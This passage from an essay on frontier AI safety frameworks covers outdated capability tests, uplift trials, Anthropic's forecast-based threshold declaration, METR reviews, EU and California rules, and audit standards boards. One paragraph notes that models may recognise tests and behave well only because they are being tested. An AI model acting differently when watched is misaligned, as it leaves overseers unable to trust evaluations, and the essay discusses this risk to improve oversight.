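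He also thinks that the surviving tests measure only the basics, and that nobody is close to measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Some newer tests are meant to address this. Irregular, a laboratory that works with AI companies and governments, released one in June 2026 that includes breaking into a restricted network. Anthropic said it would build another with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would score both whether a trick works and how much damage it could do.

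Harder tests will presumably become outdated too, and there are limits to what they can measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested could pass even difficult tests. US agencies were told to set up a classified process for testing frontier models by August 1, 2026. Secret questions would prevent developers from training on the answers, unlike the 500 published requests in the invented standard, but would also prevent independent researchers from spotting a bad test.

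When no test separates one model from the next, one option is for a company to act as if the new model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make a weapon. This is a good rule when the safeguards are ready, but it is less dependable when they would take years to build, because the company then has a strong incentive to dismiss its doubts.

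The other way is to argue from all the evidence together. Anthropic's first framework relied on tests specified in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one. By 2026 it said it could not specify in much detail which evaluations would settle the question. An argument can account for a new kind of attack the day after somebody discovers it. However, as Anthropic acknowledges, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and an auditor has no pass mark to check.

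### Measuring uplift

The thresholds for weapons concern what people can do with a model's help, so the most direct test is to compare people given the model with people who don't have it. The difference in their performance is called "uplift".

Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task without an AI model and 20 succeed, while 30 out of another 100 succeed with one. The estimated uplift is ten percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about −2 to 22 points, so the trial hasn't shown that the model helps. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would shrink to between about 6 and 14 points, but few companies can recruit 2,000 people for laboratory work every time they finish a model.

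In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these randomized controlled trials. Models can change during a trial, and participants get better at using them. The comparison group changes too, because ordinary tools increasingly have AI built in. Even a careful trial can therefore produce results about a model that its developer has already replaced. Some practitioners are building standard libraries of tasks and keeping numbered versions of their testing software so that they can reuse earlier work in new trials.

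*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes standardising the trial method. It starts from four questions that social scientists ask of any experiment: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the treatment caused the difference, whether the task measures the intended ability, and whether the result holds elsewhere. It adds transparency, so that other people can repeat and verify the trial. These questions should stay useful much longer than any particular list of tasks.

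NIST's AI centre is also working on guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an earlier draft, on automated benchmarks, which was open for comment until March 2026. The centre has also pointed out that a benchmark often measures something narrower than its users claim. Getting maths problems right, for example, is not the same as mathematical reasoning. Common methods would help outsiders compare companies' results, but guidance on how to run a trial doesn't establish how much uplift is too much.

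### A threshold crossed on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an extreme case, because no benchmark could show whether it has been crossed. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration.

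Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve that, since researchers also need computers to run their experiments.

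Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that it wants to detect a runaway process, and that a steady trend may continue as it is. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the definition excludes cases where AI does most of the research while other sources of progress run out, which a regulator might want to know about.

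In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Four days later, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress.

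As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Declaring a threshold on a forecast is unusually cautious, and it fits the argument that companies will be more candid when candour doesn't oblige them to stop. But this is only one case, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company that hides an important fact from investors risks expensive lawsuits, and that risk may have encouraged candour more than anything in the safety policy.

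Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kind of evidence was missing. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms, which gave Anthropic the right to veto the whole review, although it redacted nothing.

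### What Europe and California require of a revision

Two sets of outside rules now limit how companies can revise their frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must give each update a version number, a date and an explanation, and get it to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

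The code also requires a company to define measurable levels for each major risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. When a model reaches the top level, the company has to add another. This keeps the company from running out of levels, but it doesn't guarantee a good test for the new one.

The code can go out of date. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code "as appropriate", and the code's drafters suggested one at least every two years. That would mean a first review by summer 2027.

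California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its justification. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies choose most of the content of their frameworks, and the law makes the promises in them binding. Outsiders therefore have something to enforce, but cautious companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague.

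Anthropic handles its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its separate, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Changing the voluntary policy, such as by dropping the commitment to pause, therefore doesn't necessarily change the document that California can enforce.

Neither set of rules has given the public much to judge beyond documents such as the compliance frameworks and their changelogs. The code's signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, which doesn't appear to have published an assessment of any revision and gained enforcement powers only in August 2026. California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone over a framework change either. Annual reviews are also slow for this technology. At the recent pace measured by METR, the tasks AI systems can complete become about ten times longer in a year, so the duty to reassess early matters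 more than the yearly deadline.

### Quick frameworks and thorough standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards. The companies had moved quickly and dealt with specific dangers, naming the capabilities they feared and what would trigger a new evaluation. Some provided for external testing, which the standards rarely mention. The general risk standards also didn't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents.

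The standards were better at making a company explain how it manages risk. A company following a standard has to define what it means by risk, justify its criteria, give the work enough resources and check whether the whole system is effective. The frameworks often left those points unstated. In particular, they didn't connect their thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm.

That omission can hide large differences. Suppose a model reaches "high" for both biological weapons and hacking. If the first creates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the second creates a one-in-ten yearly chance of an attack that kills ten, the expected toll is one. Both dangers get the same label, although the first is a hundred times larger. Nobody knows these probabilities, but a company already makes a rough guess about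 them whenever it decides which safeguards are enough.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. A future standard would set criteria for when a company must update its risk management and list in advance the possible responses to a bad result, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development. The standards they compared were too abstract to do this for frontier AI and were updated too rarely.

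### A standing board for audit standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) proposes a permanent body that would keep updating the methods auditors use. It argues that fixed audit standards are actively harmful, because having many inconsistent and outdated ones lets companies choose easy tests. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. In early 2023, other people used the same kind of model to build AutoGPT, a program that carries out multi-step plans, a use that ChatGPT's developer had not anticipated in its own tests.

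The board would have auditors examine what a company's finished model can do, how the company trains and monitors its models, and whether its staff take safety seriously. The closest parallel is in accounting. In the United States, a private board sets accounting rules under the securities regulator's oversight. That board's members must cut ties with former employers, and a separate group handles urgent new questions between larger revisions.

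The main argument for such a board is that those bound by a rule shouldn't be the ones to rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board of directors approves them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's public mission. In April 2026 the company gave that trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which is an improvement. But policy changes don't need the trust's approval, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

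Developers see dangerous abilities first, and they may be the only people who understand why a test has stopped working. A board without access to private data would have to guess. If people from the industry staffed the board, it could protect the industry, a danger that Manheim and colleagues recognise from drug regulation. A board might also take months to make a correction that a company could make in a day.

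Much of this difficulty disappears if a company needs the board's agreement only to remove a safeguard or a promise. The company could then add a threshold or replace an outdated test immediately and explain the change afterwards. Some revisions, including Anthropic's July change to the research threshold, would be hard to classify, and those most need an outside opinion.

Anthropic accepts much of the principle. It writes in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that require outside testing and place evaluators inside AI companies. The company has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but it could end that arrangement as it ended its commitment to pause. A board would therefore need authority from a law or a contract to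 refuse a company's revision.
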